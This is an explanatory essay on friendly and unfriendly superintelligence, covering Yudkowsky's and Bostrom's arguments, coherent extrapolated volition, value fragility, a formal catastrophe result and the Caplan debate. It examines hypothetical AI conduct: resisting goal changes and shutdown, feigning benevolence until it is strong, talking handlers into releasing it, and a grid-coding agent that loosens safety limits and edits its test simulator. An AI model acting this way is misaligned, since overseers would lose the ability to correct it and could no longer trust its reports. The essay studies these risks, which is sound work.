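# Friendly and unfriendly superintelligence: why a system's goals are thought to decide what it does to humanity

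## What "friendly" and "unfriendly" superintelligence mean

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field of thought. It is friendly if its actions reliably benefit people and do not harm them, and unfriendly otherwise. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew this distinction in 2001, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took it up soon afterwards. Their central claim is that a superintelligence's goals, more than how fast it thinks or how soon it arrives, would determine whether people flourish or perish. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the claim rests on argument and on what people can learn from lesser systems.

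The definition of superintelligence used here comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A superintelligence must outperform humans in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It could run on one computer, many networked computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excluded Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, because it was good only at chess. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community. They can do things no individual could, but they are too loosely organized to count as one intellect, and nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community".

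### Goals

Most of the remaining terms concern goals, and a commute can illustrate them. A woman gets into her car to drive to work, drives to work to do her job, and does her job to make money. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses a similar chain and calls each link a subgoal. The usual term now is instrumental goal, which means something a person or system pursues only because it serves another goal. Suppose she wants the money to raise her children, and wants them to do well for no further reason. Their doing well is her final goal, or supergoal in Yudkowsky's term. If she loses her car keys, she takes the train, so her instrumental goal changes but her final goal doesn't. Goal content is what her goals are about, in this case her children's welfare. It is distinct from how well she pursues her goals, so a faster car could get her to work sooner without changing why she goes.

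In the goal system Yudkowsky proposed for an AI, value flows backward along such chains. In his example, a mind rates the future in which it does A at 23.75 and the future in which it does not at 8.94, so A is worth the difference, 14.81. An event with an 83 percent chance of leading to A is then worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the outcome A leads to becomes less valuable, so that A is worth only 10.06, the event's value automatically falls to 8.35. Instrumental goals get all their value from the final goal, and the system has nothing above that goal to correct it.

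Much of the debate depends on two claims about goals. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals lead to similar instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, because these help achieve nearly any final goal. Neither claim follows from the definitions of "friendly" and "unfriendly", so each needs an argument.

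### Friendly conduct and friendly motives

Yudkowsky was writing for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By "friendly" he meant "a set of external behaviors that a human would roughly call 'friendly'", and the word implied no particular internal mechanism. Copying the human instinct for friendship would be one way to get the behaviour, if it worked. He would even accept an AI that always took the first option in alphabetical order, provided that this produced friendly conduct and went on doing so while the AI rewrote its own code, though he did not expect it to. As far as anyone knows, coherent action comes from modelling the world and predicting results, so a designer who wants friendly behaviour has to care about the AI's internal workings.

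The definition covers every AI that can make real-world plans, including those far beyond the human level, so good behaviour from a weak system is not enough to show that its design is friendly. Yudkowsky ruled out any design that depends on the AI staying unintelligent or believing something false, since such a design would fail once the AI improved. He compared this to engineering a bridge for tanks, which can also carry a minivan. Similarly, an AI that stays friendly with enormous power would probably be friendly in charge of traffic lights, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

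Two years later Bostrom used the same word to describe a system's motives. He called it crucial to provide a superintelligence with "human-friendly motivations" and, citing Yudkowsky, wrote that "its top goal should be friendliness". The two senses would usually apply to the same machines, but not always. A system with kind motives and poor judgement might do great harm, and a system that cared nothing for people might, in the right circumstances, do them only good. Under the earlier definition, which is based on what a system does, the first system is unfriendly and the second is friendly, as long as its benefits are reliable. Whether circumstances could ever make them reliable is a separate, harder question.

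### Indifference

In Yudkowsky's view, an unfriendly superintelligence need not be malicious, although the word suggests malice and many films depict it. He counted Skynet, the murderous computer of *Terminator 2*, as obviously unfriendly but thought it a bad guide to the danger, because he saw resentment and rebellion as products of human evolution that would not arise in a machine on their own. His own example of the danger is a computer that runs a city's traffic.

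Two versions of this traffic controller could behave identically for a long time. In the friendly version, clearing congestion is an instrumental goal: the controller does it to help people arrive on time, without harming others. In the other version, smooth traffic is a final goal, pursued for its own sake, so the controller might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds. Yudkowsky insisted that this would be "an ordinary, everyday traffic controller" that had never considered that running people over is bad, rather than a fanatic that ranks traffic above human life.

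A friendly controller might also kill somebody through a factual error or a bad prediction. Yudkowsky called this a non-malicious mistake and ranked it among the least terrifying failures. The death would count as a loss under the system's own final goal, so the system would trace the cause and become less likely to repeat it. The indifferent controller aims only to raise average speeds, so it would not treat the death as a mistake if speeds went up.

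Bostrom's counterpart to the traffic controller is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He imagined well-meaning programmers giving it this goal by mistake. It then turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and resists every attempt to change its goal. Bostrom also saw a danger in builders who succeed in making a superintelligence that serves only them, because everyone else would depend on their goodwill. He thought that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. The exact division concerned him less, because if the benefits are vast enough, even a tiny share would be enough for a very long and very good life.

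### Why "friendly" is hard to define

Exterminating humanity is clearly unfriendly, but most other cases are harder to classify. Yudkowsky expected twenty futurists to give twenty different accounts of friendly behaviour. Some of that disagreement is about facts. In his example, two political parties on an imaginary planet fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both ultimately want fewer accidents. A friendly traffic controller there would direct cars to whichever side has fewer accidents. Evidence can't settle other disagreements, such as whether a doctor is unfriendly for giving a terminally ill patient a lethal injection at the patient's informed request.

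Yudkowsky's shorthand for friendliness was "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which he meant for human readers and not for a machine. Any one-line definition invites counterexamples. Sceptics often cited an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and converts the whole Solar System into computers to do it, wiping out humanity in the process. Yudkowsky replied that the example shocks only because everyone, including the sceptic, already knows that this is unfriendly. People can apply the standard without being able to write it down, and an AI that fully understood it would not need the one-line definition.

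Yudkowsky proposed "volition-based friendliness" as a working model. A friendly system would not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, would try to do something about them where they occur, and would try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. Death would be bad only to the extent that somebody does not want to die. This model leaves many hard questions to the individuals concerned, but it does not eliminate them. He quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, which is set partly in a software society where nobody can intervene in a citizen's mind without consent. A citizen who goes mad there may suffer for ages, too damaged to authorize help. This raises the questions of whether the citizen could have authorized help in advance and what exactly counts as consent.

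Yudkowsky based the ultimate standard on what humans have in common. He argued that if all of humanity's preferences were added together, selfish wishes would cancel out because each favours a different person, while altruistic wishes would reinforce one another. If 95 percent of people think it fair to divide the Solar System equally, and each of the other 5 percent thinks it fairer to own all of it, the 5 percent don't even agree with one another. But this sum removes only wishes that differ from person to person. If most people disliked the same outsiders, perhaps out of ignorance, their dislike would add up just as altruism does. Yudkowsky allowed for taking the sum over a "normative" humanity, one with its errors corrected, but the result would then depend on whatever does the correcting.

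### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is largely an attempt to describe that correction. It begins with a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but not get him the diamond. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

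Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, a superintelligence would take its goals from what humankind would want, described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. If Fred decides to murder Steve, he may say it is because Steve hurts others, when in fact he simply hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his hatred. A less hateful Fred would be horrified at the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition. Bostrom had made a similar suggestion in 2003, which was to ask a superintelligence to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had better memories and minds and had thought about it very long and carefully.

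Yudkowsky added three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how far it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person today. The system acts where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and clearly. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a firm preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one of 60 percent. Blocking an outcome also takes less agreement than steering toward one. For example, if our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Where the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI leaves the question pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down.

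Yudkowsky recognised that someone could claim to carry out Fred's volition while Fred protested. He would not believe a politician who did so, and he thought that between humans, Fred's "I still disagree" should settle the matter. He held an AI to a different rule because humans extrapolate badly and have an evolved taste for meddling in other people's lives for their own good. But this exemption is only as sound as the AI's extrapolation, and it is hard to see how anyone would check that, since the results may, by design, be things that living people would not have thought of. Calling a process "extrapolated volition" doesn't guarantee anything either. Yudkowsky remarked that one could give that name to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes off the leaves. The formula also refers to humankind without settling whether that includes infants, people with severe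 dementia or, indirectly, animals.

Yudkowsky did not think that this was the main problem. He called defining friendliness "a life-or-death problem, but not *the* life-or-death problem". Designers would also have to keep a goal fixed while the system rewrote itself, which he considered relatively straightforward in theory. The hard part was to specify a goal that does what its programmers think it does. An AI with a reward button that users press when pleased might fill the solar system with ever larger records of total reward. An AI trained to make humans smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces. In both cases the programmers failed to get their ideal into the machine, and a better account of the ideal would not have helped. Yudkowsky compared defining friendliness to explaining why you want to fly to London, and building it into a machine to explaining a Boeing 747. He suspected that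 people argued about friendliness so much because it was the easy and enjoyable part.

### From "friendly AI" to "alignment"

Researchers now mostly speak of alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. Bostrom, at least, treats this as the old problem under a new name. His web page describes his 2003 paper as a case for solving ["what is now called the AI alignment problem"]. The two terms do not mean quite the same thing, however, because "friendly" describes how a system treats people in general, while "aligned" describes a match with the goals or values of some person or group. A superintelligence that faithfully served a small clique would be aligned with the clique and unfriendly to everyone else. "Aligned" also suits modest systems better, since one can ask whether a customer-service chatbot is aligned with its operator's wishes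 without considering its effect on humanity's future.

The systems changed as well as the word. In Yudkowsky's 2001 design, friendliness was the only top-level goal, and every other goal derived its value from it. Bostrom also recommended an explicit structure with a clearly identified top goal, partly because a system built that way would have reason to keep the goal it started with. Yudkowsky expected programmers to teach an AI much of what friendliness requires by answering its questions and explaining their reasons, and neither he nor Bostrom pictured a list of rules typed in by hand. The programmers would still design the structure that received the teaching and know where in it the final goal was.

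Developers of today's AI systems write the training procedure and choose the examples and rewards. Whatever goals a system has form during training, as in the smiling-face example. Developers can no longer point to the place where the final goal is written. They have to infer what the system is pursuing, and whether it has a final goal at all, from its behavior or from a partial view of its internal workings.

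## The case that a superintelligence's goals decide the outcome

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagined a visit from extraterrestrials who would almost certainly be far more intelligent than humans and have far better technology. Humanity's future would then "depend entirely on the content of their goals and desires". The paper applies much the same reasoning to superintelligent machines, except that people will build the machines and may be able to influence their goals.

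The argument behind this comparison has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence could achieve most of what it aims at.
2. Its level of intelligence does not fix what it aims at.
3. Most possible aims leave out things that people need.
4. A superintelligence would keep its aims and resist attempts to change them.
5. Therefore its aims decide what happens to people.

Bostrom had made most of this argument by 2003, when he wrote about choosing a superintelligence's top goal that "our entire future may hinge on how we solve these problems". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes the case today in *The Problem* (2024, last updated December 2025). Beyond the five steps above, MIRI holds that developers using anything like present methods would very probably give a superintelligence the wrong aims, and it concludes that the expected result of building one is human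 extinction.

### The premises

To support the first premise, MIRI suggests imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that their technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments and construction take time, but it treats the picture as a minimum, since a superintelligence might also think better than any human. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might well have no rival. It could kill other agents, change their minds or block their attempts to interfere, and even one confined to an isolated computer with a text screen might persuade its handlers to let it out. Its lead over everyone else would depend partly on the speed of takeoff, which is a separate dispute.

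The second premise is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligence can serve any goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals.

The third premise is that a superintelligence could kill people without being hostile to them, if its goal leaves out what they need. People need breathable air, a narrow range of temperatures, fresh water and land for crops. A superintelligence whose goal doesn't include these things would set them at whatever level suits the goal, and most levels would kill us. MIRI thinks most goals a superintelligence might have would be very bad for people. It adds that not knowing which goal the system will have doesn't make a good outcome as likely as a bad one, just as a lottery ticket can win or lose but is much more likely to lose.

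The word "most" in the third premise is imprecise, because there is no agreed way to count possible goals and developers don't choose goals at random. But a system's goals decide the outcome whether most possible goals are terrible or wonderful. This follows if the system can get most of what it aims at, will keep aiming at it, and has intelligence that doesn't determine its goals. The third premise adds a reason for alarm, and someone who accepts that goals decide the outcome can still be optimistic about which goals a superintelligence would have.

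### Why goals matter more as ability grows

Suppose a system's goal is to have as much as possible of something, such as computer hardware, and it has no hostility toward people. The world contains 100 units of resources, with 50 used for hardware and 50 supporting people, who need 20 to survive. If the system can shift only 10 units to hardware, people keep 40 and live comfortably. A system with the same goal that can shift 50 units leaves people with nothing, and they cannot survive.

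If the goal also counts people's needs, up to 20 units, and ranks them ahead of further hardware, the system still takes everything above those 20 units.

| Units the system can shift | Left for people if the goal ignores them | Left for people if the goal counts their needs up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 0 | 20 |

Until the system can shift more than 30 units, the two goals give identical results, so nobody could tell them apart by watching where the resources go. Beyond that point the results diverge, and with the strongest system, one goal leads to everybody dying and the other to everybody living, though rather poorly. A goal of making people prosperous would widen the range further, since the system would move resources toward people instead. Depending on which of these goals it has, a system that can shift 10 units leaves people with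 between 40 and 60, and one that can shift 50 leaves them with between 0 and 100.

The example supports Yudkowsky's warning against judging a design by how a weak system behaves. It also shows why the argument concerns superintelligence in particular. A thermostat with the wrong goal makes a room too warm, but it lacks the power to do much more harm.

The example assumes that the indifferent system always wants more hardware. A system that wanted only 70 units would stop there and leave people 30. MIRI would answer this with instrumental convergence, since even a system with all the hardware it wanted could use more resources to make sure of keeping it. The example also assumes that nobody fights back and that no second system with different goals competes for the same units. These assumptions are more serious, because if people or other systems can stop a system from shifting more than 30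 units, its goal matters much less.

### Why a system would keep its goals

A capable system with a bad goal might not let people replace that goal, because it would judge the change by the goal it already has. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a story about Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people. If someone offered him a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, he would probably refuse it. He would be glad afterward to have taken it, but he has to decide beforehand, and by his present wishes a future in which he kills people is a bad one.

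The reasoning doesn't depend on Gandhi's being good. If a system's goal is to make paperclips and it foresees that a rewrite would change that goal to making staples, it will also foresee fewer paperclips. Its present goal therefore gives it a reason to avoid the rewrite, even if it has no pride in that goal or attachment to its own identity. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity, and he considers it in a sense more basic than survival for software. A program that can copy itself loses little when somebody deletes one copy if another carries on with the same final goal. An intelligent system will, however, drop an instrumental goal whenever it finds a better way to achieve its final goal.

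Bostrom listed four situations in which a system might change even its final goals:

- Others can inspect its goals, and it gains by having different ones. For example, it might come to value keeping promises for their own sake so that others will trust it in a deal.
- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion moves.
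- Part of its goal takes up storage or computing time and is so unlikely ever to matter that discarding it is cheaper.

In the first and last of these cases, the system changes its goal because the change serves its current goal. The third case is more hopeful because a designer might build in a wish to become better, though the system would then protect that wish.

By the same reasoning, a friendly system would try to stay friendly. Bostrom argued in 2003 that someone who sets out to become a person who wants to hurt you was never your friend. Yudkowsky and colleagues concluded that designers should build a system that prefers to be friendly, because a separate conscience module would have to restrain a system that had other goals. They hoped that programmers could one day guarantee what a system was trying to do, even if they could not guarantee that it would succeed. For example, nobody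 could tell by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Kasparov, but they might be able to tell that it was searching for winning positions rather than losing ones.

Such a guarantee would need to be very strong. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that an AI improving itself might make a million successive changes to its code. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one of them did. The Gandhi argument covers only changes whose effects the system predicts correctly, so a system may try to keep its goal and still fail.

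The same reasoning suggests that an unfriendly system would resist correction. MIRI writes that a system would treat an attempt to change its goal as an obstacle, like a wall in the path of a robot pushing a ball uphill, unless the new goal served the old one just as well. Its makers can overrule it while it is weak but not once it is strong, so they have to get the goal right before then. They may not know that they have failed, because a system that expects its makers to shut it down or rewrite it has a reason to act benevolently until it no longer needs to. Yudkowsky and colleagues raised this possibility in 2010.

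Even a well-meant goal could be a bad one to keep permanently. They noted that an AI with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Muehlhauser and Bostrom made the same point about the ancient Greeks. A goal that specifies how to improve on our present values would avoid this, and coherent extrapolated volition is an attempt at such a goal. But the system would hold on to that method as firmly as to anything else, so a mistake in it would last.

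### Whether a superintelligence would have a goal to keep

All of this assumes that the system has a fairly coherent goal. Bostrom described human motivation as an ecology of competing drives, plans and ideals that shift with our state, and he doubted that most of us have a top goal. He therefore applied his argument only to a system with a clearly identified top goal. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) similarly limits its argument, in a footnote, to future systems whose goals refer to states of the world. This excludes the reinforcement learning agents of the time, whose only goal was to maximize a reward signal and which might seize control of the signal.

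Developers of current AI systems don't write an explicit top goal into them, so MIRI defines goal-orientation by behaviour. It calls an AI goal-oriented if it "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome", whatever it feels, if anything. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as being goal-oriented. The original plan for a large project often fails within the first month. To finish, people have to notice the failure and find another way to the same target, and the same should hold for a machine. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which changes its tactics as soon as an opponent blocks them and never eases off out of mercy.

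This argument gives good reason to expect very capable systems to be tenacious, but weaker reason to expect them to protect their goals. The chess program Stockfish is extremely tenacious, yet it would do nothing to stop a programmer from rewriting it to lose, because its calculations cover only positions on a chessboard. To resist the programmer, a system would need an aim that extends beyond its present task and an understanding that people might alter it. An AI working as an engineer could be relentless about finishing a bridge without caring about anything that happened after the bridge opened.

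MIRI expects the gap to narrow because customers want systems that can carry out longer and longer projects, and a change to a system's goals at any point in a years-long project would interfere with that project. That seems right, but how far a system would go to protect its goals depends on how far into the future they reach and how much of the world they cover, and the definition of "superintelligence" specifies neither.

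### The fragility of value

Writing people's needs into the goal protects them only if the goal covers every need, because a surplus of one doesn't make up for the lack of another. Suppose the 20 units people need in the 100-unit example consist of 5 each for food, water, air and warmth, and the designers forget to include air. Everyone then suffocates, even though the strongest system leaves people 15 units, three quarters of what they need.

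In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky made the broader claim that a future not shaped by a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". One of his examples was a mind that shares nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might work out the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Each replay would be excellent, but the future as a whole would be worthless, or at least not one that most of us would call good.

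A capable system has a reason to explore, because a system that never tries anything new never finds better methods. But that reason lasts only while the system expects to find something better. People tire of a favourite song without believing that a better one exists, so the need to explore doesn't show that any capable system would acquire something like human boredom.

Muehlhauser and Helm examined what would happen if something powerful enforced each of the best-known moral theories. They imagined an unstoppable genie who announces that it will return in fifty years, collect a consistent set of moral principles and impose them on the universe forever. They called it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told. Its important properties are that it has enormous power and that it takes rules literally, recognizing only precise ones.

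A superintelligence instructed to maximize pleasure might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating the same experience. Restricting the instruction to human pleasure doesn't help much. According to some neuroscience research, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation, so the efficient method is to alter everyone's brain until lying still on the ground feels wonderful. An instruction to minimize human suffering is worse, because painlessly killing everyone would reduce suffering to zero.

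Giving a superintelligence the goal of satisfying people's desires lets people decide what it pursues, but their desires contradict one another, and one person often gets what he wants only if somebody else doesn't. It might be easier for a powerful system to rewire everyone to want something simple and compatible, such as lying on the ground, than to build a world that satisfied their current desires. Giving the system rules instead also causes problems, because a machine ordered never to harm a human has no permissible option when every option, including doing nothing, harms someone.

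These cases show that no familiar moral theory is safe to give to a system that would apply it literally and with unlimited power, but not that every omission is fatal. Keeping people alive takes a limited number of physical conditions, and a goal might cover those while missing most of what makes life worth living. *Value is Fragile* is about the worth of the future, which could be a great disappointment even if nobody were killed. The risk of extinction depends on whether a goal covers the conditions for survival, which is a shorter list than human values as a whole.

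Like Yudkowsky in 2004, MIRI thinks the main difficulty is getting a goal into the system (inner alignment) rather than choosing the right goal (outer alignment), which is the problem in the genie stories. It says developers are not heading for a "be careful what you wish for" catastrophe, because they are nowhere near being able to give a system the goal they choose. It also warns that a system may answer an ethics test correctly without having the values it describes. A superintelligence asked to reduce suffering, as in one of the older examples, would presumably understand that the people asking don't want to die. The danger, if there is one, is that it would have no reason to act on that understanding.

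### A formal result

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) expresses part of this argument mathematically. In its model, a designer has preferences over outcomes that the system cannot read directly. The system instead receives a proxy, a scoring rule that carries some information about those preferences. It then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the course of action with the best expected score. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning that it scores only outcomes, not how the system brought them about.

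Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. To keep passing the tests, it edits the simulator. These changes raise both its score and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent couldn't do this, because it would struggle to get a single change accepted. The designer could patch this loophole once someone noticed it, but the authors argue that there are too many others to list in advance.

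Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. A robot with a random, untrained control program falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random scoring rule rearranges the world into something nobody wanted. A catastrophe is an average result worse than a threshold set somewhere between these two outcomes. A catastrophe in this sense can involve deaths but need not.

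Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the designer's preferences if the system is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D(T, B) / p

T is the safety threshold. B is roughly the level that comes from maximizing a random scoring rule (precisely, the average for the best such rule plus half a standard deviation). D is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

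D(T, B) = T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))

Each outcome has some probability that a fully informed system would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the system might be in. The highest of these probabilities is p. If p is small, any particular good outcome will probably be impossible, so the designer has to supply a list of roughly 1/p good outcomes for the system to fall back on.

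Marklund and colleagues suggest that for the coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of entries. No designer could supply that much. But the bound depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, the system must reach a safe one half the time, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.33 bits and the minimum is about 2.33 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. The theorem gives a lower limit, and the real requirement could be far higher, but the limit itself reaches millions of terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or p is extraordinarily small. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real system.

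The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Human preferences are more predictable, since someone who learns that I dislike blackouts on Monday can guess how I feel about them on Tuesday. A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, where preferences generalize perfectly within a group and not at all between groups. The paper argues that the number of fallbacks can stay just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. Unfortunately, it leaves more realistic kinds of generalization to future work, and the dispute about trained systems is mostly about those.

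A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns systems whose optimizing is limited. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, as long as it is allowed some, there is a proxy that produces a better result than no AI at all when the system's optimizing is suitably limited. This holds if some of the best uninformed courses of action sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem fits the 100-unit example, where a faulty goal does little damage in a system that can't pursue it far. It guarantees that a suitable limit exists but doesn't show how to find it.

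The model is narrower than the abstract's claim that the results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. In the model, the designer fixes the proxy before the system learns about its environment and never updates it, while real developers can watch what a system does and correct it. The paper itself proposes continual updating as a way to reduce the risk. It also notes that companies typically stop training early and then deploy a system with its parameters frozen, so the system is not explicitly maximizing anything while people use it. The paper leaves open whether such a system might behave as if it were. For a system that does maximize a fixed score with full knowledge of its environment, the paper makes the old worry much more precise, and the worry looks serious. How closely any superintelligence would resemble that system is still a matter of judgement.

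### "Not automatically nice"

In 2016 Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which step of the argument he rejected. Yudkowsky's version had four steps: intelligence can serve any goal, so AIs are "not automatically nice"; an AI can harm people without hating them, because it has other uses for what they are made of; AIs may gain ability very rapidly or end up far more capable than people; and unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem.

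Caplan accepted that AIs are not automatically nice, and he accepted the second statement outright. He rejected the third "at least in spirit", since he saw no reason to expect such leaps in ability. He also thought the conclusion didn't follow, because no creature, group or species is automatically nice, humanity included, so "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry. He argued that Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and this scared him no more than nasty governments already did. Given how much human error and passion have mattered in nuclear politics, he thought a larger role for AI might even make the world slightly safer.

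Yudkowsky replied by asking whether Caplan thought that a paperclip maximizer smarter than people would not be dangerous, that one of roughly human intelligence would be safe and would never become much smarter, or that nobody would build anything so un-nice except deliberately. A reader named John pressed the last point. Caplan had agreed that a system with an innocent-sounding goal such as making paperclips would take people's resources and hide its intentions, which seems to mean that someone could easily make a dangerous AI by accident, with no malevolent government involved.

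One reply to the comparison with people is that humans, though not automatically nice, start with a good deal in common, including some capacity for compassion, and nearly all of them are too weak to do without everybody else's cooperation. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* observes that an artificial agent would not automatically acquire a lust for power, or a human sense of fairness or compassion. If it were also far stronger than everyone else and needed nobody, the usual checks on people who aren't nice would be missing too. Caplan could accept all of this and still doubt that large leaps in ability are likely, which is a doubt about the first premise.

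I think Caplan was right about the logic, though, and defenders of the argument have had to do more to support it because of the gap he pointed out. Even if most possible goals are bad, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would probably have a bad one, since its goal would come out of a particular process run by people who are trying to get a good one. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments don't intervene aggressively and soon. They base that number on their low opinion of present training methods and their belief that developers would have to succeed on the first critical try. They don't try to derive it from the orthogonality thesis, and they couldn't.

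## The argument that selfishness comes from evolution, not intelligence

When Caplan said that no creature is automatically nice, he had in mind creatures produced by natural selection. In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that this history, not their intelligence, makes them selfish. In his view, a mind that people built would be neither kind nor selfish by default. He thought people found this hard to accept because their instincts for predicting other minds evolved when the only intelligent minds around were human.

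### Goals centred on the self

Yudkowsky used "selfishness" to mean having observer-centred goals, which are goals built around whoever has them. This covers more than extreme acts such as letting twenty strangers die to save oneself. Two hungry people at a table have the same goal in one sense, since each would say "I want to eat". But "I" refers to a different person in each case, so each wants the last piece of bread for himself.

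Selection acts mainly on individuals, so Yudkowsky thought it would be surprising if it had produced anything but selfish goals. Among simple organisms competing in a sea, those that get more food for themselves have more descendants than those that leave food for strangers. After enough generations, the survivors have hunger, fear and ambition, all of which serve the individual. Evolution also favours kindness to children, close relatives and allies who return favours, but he saw this as selection for the individual extending to those around it.

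Selfish drives are complex adaptations, with many parts that evolved to work together. Yudkowsky argued that they don't appear in a computer program by chance. A programmer who wanted a selfish AI would have to build in the selfishness or set up a process that produced it.

Yudkowsky argued that a mind can think about itself without caring about itself. If self-concern came from self-reference, he reasoned, a goal system would value itself, but humans value the whole human being, because that is the unit that reproduces. An AI would need a model of itself and would often want to improve its own parts, but that wouldn't make its welfare a final goal. A writer can depend on her computer for nearly everything she does without caring about the computer for its own sake.

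Yudkowsky imagined pointing at a young AI and saying "Look at that!", and the AI turning around to see what was behind it. If someone asked about its own welfare, it would reply, "The welfare of what?" An older AI would understand the question but still wouldn't see why its own welfare should matter especially. Yudkowsky thought self-interest was something added to a mind, so a friendly AI that never had any would have nothing to renounce, unlike a saint who gives up her own interests. He considered this lack of self-interest the foundation of the project, because he thought it hopeless to keep a selfish mind enslaved once it could rewrite itself.

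Evolution affected beliefs as well as goals. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, four equally able people want to be chief of a tribe. One admits that she wants the perks, and nobody supports her. Another truthfully promises to do as well as anyone else, but this inspires no one. A third lies about how good a chief she would be, but her neighbours are good at spotting lies. The fourth wins because he sincerely and wrongly believes that he would be far better than the others. Selection can thus favour people who overrate themselves and honestly think they seek power for everyone's benefit. Yudkowsky saw no reason for an AI to slant its beliefs in its own favour unless its makers recreated the conditions that produced this bias in humans, including rivals, lies and faces that give liars away.

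### The punch in the nose

If you punch a man in the nose, his adrenaline surges and he makes fists before he decides anything. Yudkowsky suggested that a young AI without such instincts, if punched, might notice only that a fist had bumped into its nose and decide to stand somewhere else next time.

To do better, the AI has to work backward through the causes of the punch. The attacker aimed his fist to do damage, for some reason the AI doesn't know. Standing somewhere else won't help, because he will adjust his aim. The AI could block the blow, persuade him not to throw it, or try to remove whatever made him want to. It might also ask whether punches in the nose serve some useful purpose, and whether it should punch itself. Once a programmer had explained that they don't, it might ask the attacker to stop valuing them.

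The AI still has no concept of an enemy. Suppose it needs 512 gigabytes of memory to control a city's traffic, and somebody who hates it removes one gigabyte. The AI can work out that its predictions will get worse, but it will have much more trouble recognizing that the person is attacking *it*, rather than its memory or the city's traffic, because the boundary between itself and the rest of the world has no special importance to it. Chess could teach it about opposition, since whatever helps one player hurts the other, but it would then have to realize that it and the person who took its memory might be opponents in the same way.

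Even an AI that understood all this would need a reason to hit back, because a punch by itself only injures somebody. One reason is deterrence. In game theory, a player using the tit for tat strategy cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, which can discourage attacks. But this works only on opponents who consider how their victim will respond, so the AI would need to know that humans do. It would also need to know about double standards, because a crowd that sees a machine punch a human may demand that the machine be destroyed. Yudkowsky's solution was for one of the programmers to punch the attacker, which would deter attacks just as well.

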